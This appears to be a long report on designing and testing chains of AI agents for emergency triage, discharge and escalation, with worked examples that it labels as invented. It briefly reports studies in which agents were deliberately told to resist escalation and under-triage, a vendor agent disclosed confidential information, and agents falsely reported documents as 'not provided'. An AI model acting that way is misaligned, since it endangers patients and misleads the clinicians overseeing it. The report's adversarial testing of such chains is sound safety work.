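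More notifications may make the problem worse. In the children's hospital survey, all 11 senior doctors who remembered missing a result agreed that there were too many alerts to focus on the important ones, compared with 8 of the other 14. An agent that emails every late result to everyone involved would probably create the same overload. An agent should instead keep each result open until a named person records what they did about it.

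### Return precautions

Return precautions are instructions on which symptoms should bring a patient back, and how quickly. They give the family a way to restart care if the hospital has made a mistake. *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* lists them among the key parts of any discharge, along with the diagnosis, the expected length of the illness, care at home and the follow-up plan.

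Doctors often leave out return precautions when they talk to patients. Vashi and Rhodes (2011), in *Sign right here and you're good to go*, analysed more than 800 audiotapes from emergency departments. According to *CEdRIC*, a guide to teaching patients during COVID-19 triage, they found that 76% of patients heard an explanation of their symptoms but only 34% heard what to do if the symptoms got worse. Written instructions may do better. *Assessing the Efficacy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a pilot audit, rated return precautions as a strong point and results still pending as a weak one. But the instructions averaged a ninth-grade reading level, and the National Institutes of Health recommends sixth grade.

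Patients also overestimate what they have understood. In *Patient-Reported Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, only 4% to 8% of participants reported poor understanding. The paper cites a contrasting study by Engel and colleagues, in which 79% of patients had gaps in their knowledge of when to return. The two studies covered different patients and hospitals, but asking "do you understand?" probably misses much of the problem. *CEdRIC* recommends teach-back instead, in which the patient explains the instructions in their own words. This checks the family's understanding, as read-back checks a receiving doctor's.

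The precautions a discharge agent writes depend largely on the diagnosis it works from. If it works from "urinary infection", it might tell the 71-year-old to see her doctor if the burning lasts more than three days. That advice is useless for the danger she is in, which is possible sepsis. Precautions for possible sepsis might tell her daughter to call an ambulance at once if her mother becomes more confused, is hard to wake or struggles to breathe. They should go to the daughter because her mother is confused. *Discharge Instructions*, a teaching page from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, advises doctors to list a definite diagnosis only when they know it. Following the same rule helps an agent avoid this error.

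How designers instruct a model strongly affects the safety of the discharge instructions it writes. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, experts rated 34 of 40 sets of discharge instructions from a generic model as unsafe, compared with 2 of 40 from a tailored one. Only 16 of the tailored model's 40 sets were safe without changes, so a clinician still has to read them before the patient does.

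### Contact after discharge

HonorHealth and other health systems have begun using agents to follow up with patients at home. Good evidence on whether these agents catch patients who are getting worse is hard to find, but simpler automation suggests where they might fail. *Association of Automated Text Messaging With Patient Response Rate After Same-Day Surgery* describes a French unit that replaced its follow-up telephone calls with automatic text messages. The unit lost contact with less than 10% of patients, down from 50%. But patients who had a complication seldom answered the text questionnaire appropriately, and a health professional had to telephone them.

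A high response rate can therefore hide failure among the patients who most need help. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, a telephone agent could ask follow-up questions, but the primary-care agents that Vatanparvar and colleagues tested did worse with stoic and terse patients. The 71-year-old might well tell a caller that she feels fine. An agent should speak to her daughter, ask about each symptom in the return precautions, and create a task for a nurse if the call goes unanswered. It also needs the list of unresolved findings to flag her confusion as significant.

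### Checks before discharge

The four checks below draw on this evidence and on the earlier rules for lowering urgency. Nobody seems to have tested the four together. A program should block the discharge plan's release until all four pass and a doctor has approved the plan. The later blood pressure readings are invented.

| Check | Passes when | The 71-year-old at 16:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved urgency | A doctor has addressed every finding behind her urgency level and lifted any ban on discharge | Fails: nobody has explained the confusion |
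| Pending results | Results that could keep her in hospital are back, and every other result has a named owner | Fails: the lactate is pending, and the urine culture has no owner after Dr Hale's shift ends at 20:00 |
| Vital signs since treatment | Readings have stayed acceptable, without further treatment, for a period the hospital sets | Fails: 118/70 at 15:10 but 104/62 at 16:30, with a NEWS2 score of 5 |
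| Return precautions | They cover the most dangerous diagnosis not yet excluded, and someone who will be with her has explained them back | Fails: the draft covers only a urinary infection |

The second check separates two kinds of pending result because some tests take days. If the hospitals in Roy and colleagues' study had kept every patient until the last result came back, they would have delayed 41% of discharges, although at most 7% of patients had a late result that might call for action. A patient can go home with a urine culture pending if its owner knows when to expect the result, what result would change the treatment and which number to call. If the owner's shift ends before the result arrives, the record should also name the person who takes over. A lactate result is needed before discharge because it helps decide whether the patient is safe to leave.

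The third check needs more than one blood pressure reading taken after the fluids, because 104/62 alone would seem to fit the draft's "recovered with fluids".

### The lactate result

At 17:05 the laboratory reports a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, more than double the threshold for a sign of septic shock. Lactate can rise for other reasons, but with her fever, new confusion and falling blood pressure, she needs urgent treatment. She is still on a monitor when the result arrives because the discharge plan failed its checks. The program sends the result to Dr Hale and withdraws the draft, as it should whenever a result is newer than the summary.

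The agent should then discard the draft and write a new summary from the record. If it only adds "lactate 4.1" to the draft, the summary will still begin with a urinary infection and end with a plan to go home. The reader would have to notice that one number contradicts the rest of the summary.

Without the checks, the patient might have left at 16:45, and the result would have arrived after every agent had finished. Most of the systems that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed could not start work in response to an event, so a typical chain would not have reacted to the result. The hospital would need a process that keeps checking for results after discharge, a doctor on duty to receive them and the daughter's telephone number. Return precautions alone might not bring the patient back, because her daughter has seen the same confusion since the morning and may not see it as new.

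## Escalating to a human and deferring a decision

When the laboratory reports the 71-year-old's lactate at 17:05, the program sends the result to Dr Hale, but she may be resuscitating another patient and not see it. The agents can recognise the danger, pass it on intact and block the discharge, but the patient can still go untreated if no human responds. The designer has to decide when the agents call someone, whom they call, and what happens if nobody answers.

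### Danger and uncertainty

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or skill because it may be dangerous. Deferral means leaving a decision to a human because the system is too uncertain to make it.

Suppose one side of a man's face began to droop 20 minutes ago and his speech is slurred. The agent has no doubt that his case is urgent, so it has no decision to defer, but he needs a stroke team immediately. Now suppose a healthy woman whose broken wrist has healed asks when she can lift boxes at work again, and her record contains two conflicting answers. The agent should leave the question to her doctor, who can safely reply tomorrow.

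| | Escalation | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Someone who can treat the danger | Someone who has the missing knowledge |
| Time limit | Minutes or hours, according to the danger | Before the decision is needed |
| While waiting | Precautions start at once | The agent does nothing that is hard to reverse |

The 71-year-old's possible sepsis calls for escalation. If her daughter were not there, the agent would also have to defer deciding whether her confusion is new. If escalations and deferred decisions shared a single "ask a human" queue, the man with the drooping face could end up behind the question about lifting boxes.

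### The threshold for escalating

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency. A needless escalation costs C_false, and a missed emergency costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of escalating is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not escalating is p × C_miss. Escalating is cheaper when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should escalate any patient whose probability of an emergency is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. That includes a patient who is 97% likely to be fine. An agent told to escalate "likely emergencies" might not escalate that patient, because it may take "likely" to mean more than 50%.

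| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Escalate above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

An auditor can also calculate from a threshold how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. If TriAgent's probabilities are accurate, its threshold of 0.183 for the critical tier suits a hospital that considers a miss about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a low ratio may be defensible there, because a patient who narrowly misses the critical tier can still be classed as "urgent", but it would be hard to defend for a decision to send someone home.

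The formula needs probabilities that match reality. Among patients to whom a model gives a 2% chance of an emergency, about 2 in 100 should have one. If the true figure is 6 in 100, a hospital with a 3% threshold would not escalate those patients, even though their actual risk is twice the threshold.

### The burden of alerts

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. A system with 95% sensitivity catches 95% of emergencies, so it alerts staff to about 28 of them. If its specificity is 85%, it raises no alert for 85% of the other 970 patients and a false alarm for about 146. Staff get about 174 alerts, of which roughly one in six is an emergency. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend 29 hours checking them all.

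If a missed emergency counts as 50 times as bad as a false alert, this is still better than a quieter system that catches fewer emergencies. But the calculation assumes that staff act on every alert. If they start ignoring alerts after seeing many false ones, which is called alert fatigue, the result can reverse. The response rates in this comparison are invented.

| | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
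|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% and 85% | 80% and 95% |
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | 174 | 73 |
| Total cost if staff act on every alert, in false alarms | 221 | 349 |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 80% | 95% |
| Emergencies that get a response | 23 | 23 |

With those response rates, the two settings help the same number of patients, but the quiet one interrupts staff less than half as often. A designer therefore needs to know how staff respond to alerts as well as how accurate the alerts are.

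Real alerts can be worse than the invented ones. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined a model sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This was an older model, but its failure shows that frequent alerts don't guarantee high sensitivity.

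The trade-off can also be favourable. *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 27 studies of digital triage tools. The review's modelling suggested that, for every 10,000 emergency visits, AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. At worst, that is ten extra false alarms for each missed case prevented, well within a ratio of 50 to 1. But these figures are modelled, and results differed greatly between studies. The threshold also depends on accurate probabilities, and for most of the prediction models, that accuracy was poorly reported.

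### Who sets the costs

The formula cannot determine how bad a miss is. Patients bear most of the harm from missed emergencies, while false alarms mostly burden staff and other waiting patients. A software supplier that chooses the default threshold is less affected by either, and may prefer whichever setting looks best in a demonstration.

The choice should therefore belong to the hospital, with emergency doctors, nurses and patients taking part. The hospital can begin by asking them how many needless reviews they would accept to find one more patient with sepsis. They should answer separately for each danger and response, because a nurse repeating a blood pressure measurement disrupts care far less than a critical-care team leaving another patient. The hospital should then record each ratio, its date and who approved it, so that an auditor can tell whether someone has changed it.

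False alarms also do more harm when few staff are free, because one needless call at 3 a.m. may occupy the only available doctor. Raising the threshold for calling on busy nights would reduce these calls, but it would let crowding lower a patient's apparent urgency, which the Emergency Nurses Association warns triage nurses against. Having a nurse check quickly before the doctor is called is usually better, provided it doesn't delay the response to an obvious emergency.

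### Learning when to defer

The simplest rule for deferral is to set a penalty, c, for asking a human and let the model decide only when it is at least 1 − c confident. This rule doesn't account for whether the human would do any better. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system on past human decisions so that it can also learn when the human would do better.

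Their system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the human. If every error costs the same, the best rejector defers when

highest probability the model gives any answer ≤ probability that the human is right

If the model is 60% likely to be right about a patient and a nurse is 75% likely to be right about the same patient, the nurse should decide, but the model should decide if its probability is 80%. The nurse may do better because she has information the model lacks, such as the patient's grey skin.

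To train both parts together, Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the model's list of possible answers. For each past case, training minimises

−log p(correct answer) − m × log p(defer)

where m is 1 if the human was right and 0 if the human was wrong. When the human was wrong, only a correct prediction lowers the loss. When the human was right, raising the probability of either the correct answer or deferral lowers it. They prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

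A designer could instead train a model alone, estimate the human's reliability separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag explain why this can fail when the model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, a human classifies one group perfectly, and a simple model could learn to classify the other group but not both groups. The model fits both groups badly when trained alone, but training it with the human's record lets it leave the first group to the human and learn the second.

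This method has two problems when the task is triage. The first is that hospital records often contain the nurse's triage level but no independent judgement of the correct one. If a designer uses the nurse's level as the correct answer, the nurse appears to be right every time, and the system learns that deferring is always best. The designer needs cases in which other clinicians have judged the urgency without seeing the nurse's level.

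The other is that the basic rule counts all errors equally. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of an emergency, and nurses judge such patients correctly 93% of the time. The model's answer, "not an emergency", is 95% likely to be right, so the rule leaves the decision to the model and nobody calls for help. But 5% is above the 2% threshold, so minimising the number of errors has led to the wrong action.

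The mathematics allows for unequal costs. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines a cost of deferring that includes both the human's errors and a cost, β, for consulting the human at all. In an emergency, the designer should also count the delay. An invented example shows how the three possible actions compare under these costs, with the cost of a false alarm set at 1.

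| Action | Expected cost | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure the patient | 50p | Below 0.5% |
| Ask a nurse to check | 0.2 + 10p | Between 0.5% and about 7% |
| Call the emergency team | 1 − p | Above about 7% |

Here a nurse's check counts as 0.2 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 10p represents the harm from delay and from the nurse's mistakes. With a nurse available, the agent asks the nurse at a probability below the 2% threshold, but calls the team only at a probability above it. If the nurse takes an hour to respond, the harm from delay grows, and the range of probabilities in which the agent asks the nurse shrinks or disappears.

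### From breast scans to changing staff

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on tasks such as classifying images and detecting hate speech, and on chest X-rays with simulated experts. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues later applied the idea to real clinical decisions with CoDoC, a system described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It learns from past cases which of the model's scores are more reliable than the clinicians' opinions, and sends cases with other scores to clinicians.

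CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives on British breast-screening records than the usual two readers with an arbitrator, and missed cancers at the same rate. It also cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested. These were past cases in which the correct diagnosis was known. A triage agent has to act while the patient's condition is still changing, so these percentages don't apply to it.

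Some 2026 research treats the humans more realistically. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) with advice that depends on the expert. Both matter in a hospital, where a rule learned from experienced day nurses may send the wrong cases to a trainee at night. A hospital that uses learned deferral should at least tell the system who is on duty, and should use a fixed rule for staff whose past decisions the system has never seen.

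### Tiers of agents

Some designers put more agents between the first decision and the human. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on the hierarchy of nurse, doctor and specialist. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasons and a yes-or-no recommendation to escalate. One "yes" in a tier can start an escalation. The tier above may accept the case or return it with feedback, and a final agent combines all the opinions.

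With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a medical triage benchmark, compared with 57.1% for the two next-best methods. The benchmark tests whether a system allocates scarce resources in line with a stated ethical preference, so the score doesn't measure how well the system recognises emergencies. In a study, clinicians' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, which still left two answers in five wrong.

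In a test of responses to unethical or unsafe medical requests, Kim and colleagues found that removing the first tier of a three-tier system hurt performance more than removing either of the others. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This is likely because a later tier cannot review a danger that the first tier never passes up, and the same applies to triage. A hospital should be wary of saving money by using its weakest model for triage.

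A clinical chain shouldn't copy two features of the design for urgent cases. First, agents in a higher tier can refuse an escalation, so an agent could prevent a human from ever seeing the patient. Second, the system chooses all its agents at the start, so if it has placed none in the next tier, there is no agent to receive an escalation.

Kim and colleagues also added agents told to classify cases as low-risk, justify doing too little and resist escalation. The system's safety score fell as they added more of these agents, although it stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. More tiers can therefore help against a few bad judgements, but they protect less when most of the agents share a bias, as agents built on one model may.

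### Confidence scores and fixed rules

A rule that calls a human only when a model's confidence is low will miss cases where the model is confident that the patient is in danger. In the tiered system, agents often requested human review with high confidence. When that confidence was above 0.90, the system had usually assessed the risk as high or critical.

Confidence can also be high when the model is wrong, as it was for every emergency that the psychiatric chatbots under-triaged. Disagreement between repeated runs of the model is a different measure of doubt, but deferring every case where the runs disagree can overwhelm the staff. With TriAgent, deferring whenever three runs disagreed would send half of all patients to a human.

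Rules on vital signs, such as the NEWS2 thresholds for urgent review, don't depend on how the model interprets the patient's story. The Royal College of Physicians also advises staff to repeat the measurements at least every four to six hours for a total score of 1 to 4 and at least hourly for a total of 5 or 6 or a score of 3 on any single measurement, and to monitor continuously for a total of 7 or more. A program can use these intervals to raise an alert when a reading is overdue, before anyone knows that the patient is worse.

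The rules would not flag the health worker with the needle injury, whose vital signs are normal, and they cannot respond to a measurement that nobody took. The model and the rules should therefore each be able to start an escalation alone. If the rules catch 70% of emergencies and the model catches 90%, together they catch 97%, provided their errors are unrelated. With false alarm rates of 8% and 10%, together they would raise false alarms for about 17% of patients without an emergency. Both depend on the same readings, so the real gain is probably smaller.

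In *StrokeGuard*, the stroke assessment system, a program uses fixed rules to decide when an assessment moves to the next stage. A separate support agent answers the caregiver's questions but can't change the assessment. If a recording fails, the program can retry, wait or accept a written description, but none of these options involves calling a person. The support agent also handles questions about emergency response, so a caregiver who says the patient is struggling to breathe and asks what to do may get a sensible answer while the assessment stays the same. Any agent that receives a report of danger needs a way to start an escalation, even if it has no other powers.

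### Calls that staff don't make or answer

Hospitals had clear thresholds for calling for help long before they had language models, but staff often didn't call. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports a randomised trial at 23 Australian hospitals. Staff could call a medical emergency team when a patient's vital signs crossed fixed limits or when they were worried about the patient. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the system, compared with 3.1 in those without it.

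But among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 in the hospitals with teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The missed calls may be one reason for the disappointing result. Software can help with missed calls, because staff may hesitate for fear of irritating a senior doctor, while a program can send an alert whenever it detects a crossed threshold.

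A program can't make the recipient act. In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at an American veterans' clinic. Clinicians left 18.1% of the alerts unopened for two weeks. Opening an alert made little difference to whether timely follow-up happened. After four weeks, 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones lacked it, and the gap was not statistically significant.

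Sending an alert to two clinicians instead of one roughly doubled the odds that nobody would follow it up in time. Each may have assumed the other would act, although alerts with two recipients could also have differed in other ways. When the radiologist also spoke to the clinician, the odds of no timely follow-up fell by 88%. These were outpatient results with deadlines of weeks, so the rates don't apply to an emergency department. The findings still give good reason to name one recipient and to track what that person does after opening the message.

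### Martha's Rule

Relatives sometimes notice a danger but can't get anyone to act on it. Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021, after her parents raised concerns about her condition. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for a right to a second opinion, and NHS England began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024.

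The rule has three parts. Staff ask patients or their families at least once a day whether the patient is getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review at any hour, and so can patients and their families.

In September and October 2024, hospitals taking part received at least 573 calls, according to NHS England's first figures. About half led to a review for acute deterioration. In 57 cases, the review changed the patient's treatment on the ward, and 14 patients moved urgently to intensive care. There was no comparison group, so the usual team might have found some of these patients anyway. But even if those 14 were the only emergencies, they would make up 2.4% of the 573 calls, which is above the 2% threshold. Staff made some of the calls, so the figure for families alone could be different.

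In a chain of agents, the family's calls should go straight to a human team. If an agent screens them, it may judge the daughter's worry against the same misleading summary that worried her. The record should also include her answer to the daily question, with the time, because "she is more confused than this morning" is a finding.

### An acknowledgement protocol

These failures suggest that an escalation protocol should have five parts: a named recipient, an acknowledgement, a time limit, a next recipient and a safe default. Nobody seems to have tested this exact combination with clinical agents. In the following example, the hospital requires a doctor to be treating the 71-year-old within 15 minutes of the lactate result. The times and the second doctor's name are invented.

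| Part | Rule | After the result at 17:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The program calls one person who is on duty and able to act | Dr Hale |
| Acknowledgement | The recipient accepts the case and states the next action | "I am going to her now and starting sepsis treatment" |
| Time limit | One limit applies to the acknowledgement and another to the action | Acknowledge by 17:08; be at her bedside by 17:20 |
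| Next recipient | Silence or a refusal sends the case to the next person automatically | Dr Osei at 17:08; the critical-care team at 17:11 |
| Safe default | Precautions apply from the start and continue if nobody answers | She stays on the monitor, the ban on discharge remains, and a nurse goes to her bedside |

The designer should set the times by working backwards from the deadline. Three recipients with three minutes each use 9 of the 15 minutes, which leaves 6 for the last one to reach the patient. If each recipient answers 80% of calls in time, two of them cover 96% of calls and three cover 99.2%. This assumes that their absences are unrelated. Dr Hale and Dr Osei may be at the same cardiac arrest, so the third recipient should come from outside the department.

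Dr Hale's acknowledgement stops only the first clock. If nobody has recorded an examination by 17:20, the program calls the next person even though Dr Hale accepted the case, because another emergency may have delayed her on the way to the patient.

Under the safe default, silence must never count as approval. If the patient needs treatment, keeping her where she is isn't enough, so the default must bring a person to her. The hospital could also approve standing orders in advance, such as for blood tests that a nurse may do without waiting for a doctor. For a patient at home, the default might be to tell the family to call an ambulance.

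A deferred question can have a gentler default. The woman asking about lifting boxes can keep avoiding it until her doctor replies. But if she mentions that her hand has turned cold and numb, the program should turn the deferral into an escalation, with a new recipient and deadline.

Only a human should close an escalation, and the record should include the reason for closing it. The timers need to run in a separate program from the agents, so that they keep running if a model stops responding. To limit alert fatigue, the program should keep one open escalation per patient and add new findings to it. A finding that makes the danger more immediate should still trigger a new call.

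### Duke's telephone agent

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina uses an AI agent to answer its nurse triage line. The agent, Sage, built by Ellipsis Health, collects information from callers and filters out requests that don't need a nurse, such as scheduling (Yesil, 2026, *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*). In December, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the institute would extend Sage from a pilot to all eight of its locations.

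During the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%. The projected saving is 7,200 staff hours a year. Nurses with fewer scheduling calls may well reach sick patients sooner, but these figures don't show whether they did. For every 1,000 calls, 490 that would once have gone straight to a nurse now go to the agent or somewhere else first. If 1% of those were urgent, about five callers would depend on the agent to recognise the danger.

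Yesil notes that a low-grade fever can be a sign of life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy, and that a fall in calls doesn't show that clinical decisions are safer. The published results concern workload, and no figures seem to be available on missed emergencies, false alarms or how long urgent callers wait for a nurse. It is also unclear whether urgent callers get a live transfer or a callback. Ellipsis Health has announced that it will add triage protocols from another company, Clearstep, to Sage, but that doesn't establish which protocols Duke uses.

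An agent that recognises a fever but queues the patient for a callback, instead of transferring the call, has identified the emergency without escalating it. Cleveland Clinic's *Answering the call one click nurse triage* reports that staff there, where operators use a list of key words to pick out urgent symptoms, found that some patients who needed attention sooner were waiting for callbacks.

WSOC-TV's *How AI is improving care, reducing burnout in Charlotte's healthcare systems* reported that Atrium Health's telephone agent contacted 15,000 patients with high blood pressure within a couple of weeks, and that more than 600 of them (about 4%) went on to receive further nursing care. That figure doesn't show how many needed urgent help or how many the agent missed. Caffrey (2026), in *Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits*, describes another cancer service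 that pairs AI-supported triage with oncology nurses. Its procedure has five stages: capture, understand, prioritise, act and document. A telephone agent can do the first three well and still leave the caller without help if nobody acts.

The supplier Infinitus (2026) announced a system that scores the danger after every exchange in a call, whatever the caller's stated reason for ringing, and claimed that it had missed no emergencies in real use. Scoring every exchange is a sensible way to catch dangerous symptoms that patients mention in passing when they ring about a prescription. But a miss rate of zero means little without knowing how many emergencies there were. Zero misses in 30 emergencies would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%, and zero misses in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. The false alarm rate matters too, because a system could avoid missing emergencies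 by escalating every call.

On a cancer phone line, a fixed rule could require a live transfer whenever a patient on chemotherapy reports a fever or shivering, even if the call began as a request to move an appointment. The agent should stay on the line until a nurse accepts the call. If no nurse answers within the time limit, it should call the doctor on duty. If that fails, it should tell the patient to go to an emergency department, and it should alert the department that the patient is coming.

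## Testing the chain before use and monitoring it afterwards

A chain can contain every safeguard described so far and still lose a patient's urgency, because an agent may ignore a rule or apply it to the wrong facts. A hospital needs to test the chain on cases with known answers before any patient depends on it. The Stanford system built from the best components showed that testing each agent separately isn't enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also argues that interactions between components can cause failures that no component has on its own.

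Nobody seems to have validated a complete test plan for clinical chains. The plan below combines methods from other fields with the evidence on lost urgency.

| Step | What the tester does | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the whole chain and scores every message as well as the final plan | The handoff that loses urgency |
| 2 | Runs pairs of cases that differ in one urgent finding | The stage at which that finding stops mattering |
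| 3 | Deletes or softens the urgency in a message on purpose | Whether a later agent notices and acts |
| 4 | Gives the same cases to a single agent with the full record | Whether dividing the work causes the loss |
| 5 | Repeats the tests after any change to a model, prompt or tool | Faults that the change introduced |

The test set also needs patients who can safely wait, so that the tester can count false alarms.

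### Scoring every handoff

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked together on behalf of different people or organisations. None of the tasks was clinical. The researchers scored what the computer environment recorded, whether the final product was correct, and how each agent behaved in its messages. In a dispute over a service failure, two agents filed matching settlements of $24,000 and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information, and the vendor's side scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

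A clinical tester can compare the patient's record, the message and what the receiving agent did. The logs must be complete, because Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that gaps can make an agent appear to have invented something when it did not.

Urgency counts as intact only if the message includes the urgency level, the findings behind it, and any deadline or ban on discharge, still worded as a requirement for the next agent. Four measures follow from this definition.

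- Urgency retained at a handoff = urgent cases intact after it ÷ urgent cases intact before it
- Unexplained downgrades = urgent cases in which an agent lowered the urgency without new evidence ÷ all urgent cases
- Under-triage at the end = urgent cases that the final plan treats as able to wait ÷ all urgent cases
- Time to acknowledgement = time when a named person accepts the case − time when the urgent finding entered the record

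The last measure counts time from when the finding enters the record. If it counted from when the program sends an alert, a chain that took 20 minutes to detect the danger would appear to have responded at once.

### A worked example with 200 urgent cases

The figures in this example are invented. The first row covers the triage agent's own record, before any handoff.

| Stage | Intact before | Intact after | Retained | Unexplained downgrades |
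|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent records the case | 200 | 190 | 95.0% | Not applicable |
| Triage agent to diagnostic agent | 190 | 186 | 97.9% | 1 |
| Diagnostic agent to discharge agent | 186 | 153 | 82.3% | 24 |
| Discharge agent to approving doctor | 153 | 150 | 98.0% | 2 |

Urgency reaches the doctor intact in 150 of the 200 cases. Of the 50 losses, 33 occurred in the diagnostic agent's message, but an auditor who saw only the total might blame the discharge agent, which wrote the final plan. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the diagnostic agent's handoff and the one before it, since the 95% confidence interval for retention is about 76% to 87% for the former and 95% to 99% for the latter. If the diagnostic agent's message retained urgency 98% of the time, the doctor would receive about 179 cases with urgency intact.

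The unexplained downgrades total 27, or 13.5% of the urgent cases. Because 24 of them occurred at the failing handoff, the tester should first check whether a program there rejects downgrades that lack new evidence.

A damaged message doesn't always lead to an unsafe plan. Suppose a fixed rule blocks the discharge in 22 of the 50 cases with damaged messages, and the chain under-triages 6 of the 150 cases with intact ones. The final plans then under-triage 28 + 6 = 34 of the 200 patients, or 17%.

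Suppose staff acknowledge 160 of the other 166 patients, 148 of them within the three-minute limit. The median time for those 160 might be only 90 seconds, but it leaves out the 40 patients whom nobody acknowledged. The tester should also report the share of all urgent cases acknowledged in time, which is 148 out of 200, or 74%.

### Finding the cause

The table shows where urgency is lost, but not why. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three groups, based on 150 detailed records of agent teams at work. Human annotators agreed closely when they applied this classification (a kappa of 0.88). The tasks included coding and mathematics, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure frequencies it reports don't carry over to a current clinical chain. The groups are still useful because they suggest different repairs.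 The examples below are invented.

| Group | Example at the failing handoff | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| System design | The message template has no field for a dangerous reading that later improved | Add a field for the worst reading |
| Misalignment between agents | The diagnostic agent knows that the confusion is new but doesn't pass this on | Have a program copy the finding, and require a read-back |
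| Task verification | No agent checks whether the lactate result has arrived | Block the plan until that check passes |

If most of the 33 losses involve the missing template field, a more capable model may help very little. One loss can have several causes, so the tester should allow more than one label per loss, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does.

Shekkizhar and colleagues describe further failures that could arise when a hospital buys agents from different companies. Lead agents often submitted their work before other agents had replied. They also reported documents as "not provided" without contacting the agent that held them. In a hospital, a discharge agent might write "no lactate available" without querying the laboratory system.

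### Pairs and damaged messages

Paired cases show whether a particular finding affects the chain's decisions. For example, two invented 29-year-olds both have painful urination and normal vital signs, but one is alert and the other is newly confused. The alert patient belongs at level 4 and the confused patient at level 2. If their triage records differ but the diagnostic agent's messages about them are the same, the confusion was lost between the triage record and the message.

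The tester should run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same case. Some pairs of versions should differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a relative's remark that "it's just another infection", which should not change the urgency.

To test the receiving agent, the tester can damage a message on purpose while leaving the original record intact.

| Change to the message | Correct response |
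|---|---|
| Delete "new confusion" | Find it in the record or ask the sender |
| Change "a doctor sees her by 14:20" to "review soon" | Restore the deadline from the record |
| Change "lactate pending" to "lactate normal" | Compare it with the laboratory record and reject it |
| Make no change | Continue without raising an alarm |

The unchanged messages matter because an agent that queried every message would otherwise appear to detect all the damage.

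Most agents will probably do badly on this test. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, even though the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which later agents in a sequence committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

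An agent may also notice a contradiction without acting on it. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a shopping agent saw that a warehouse list contradicted a merchant's claim to be out of stock, but it still abandoned the purchase. The tester should therefore score detection and response separately. Agents in that study checked one another's work when a fixed procedure forced them to, so the best repair for a failed test is probably a program that compares each message with the record.

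The test instructions shouldn't hint that something is missing. Agents mostly contacted one another when the task named the documents that another agent held, and otherwise left gaps unexplored. A test that includes an instruction such as "check for omitted findings" would therefore overestimate how often agents look for them unprompted.

### Comparing the chain with a single agent

To find out whether dividing the work causes the losses, the tester can run the same cases through three set-ups that use the same model, tools and computing budget.

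| Chain using messages | Chain with the full record for every agent | Single agent with the full record | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The messages |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The division into roles |
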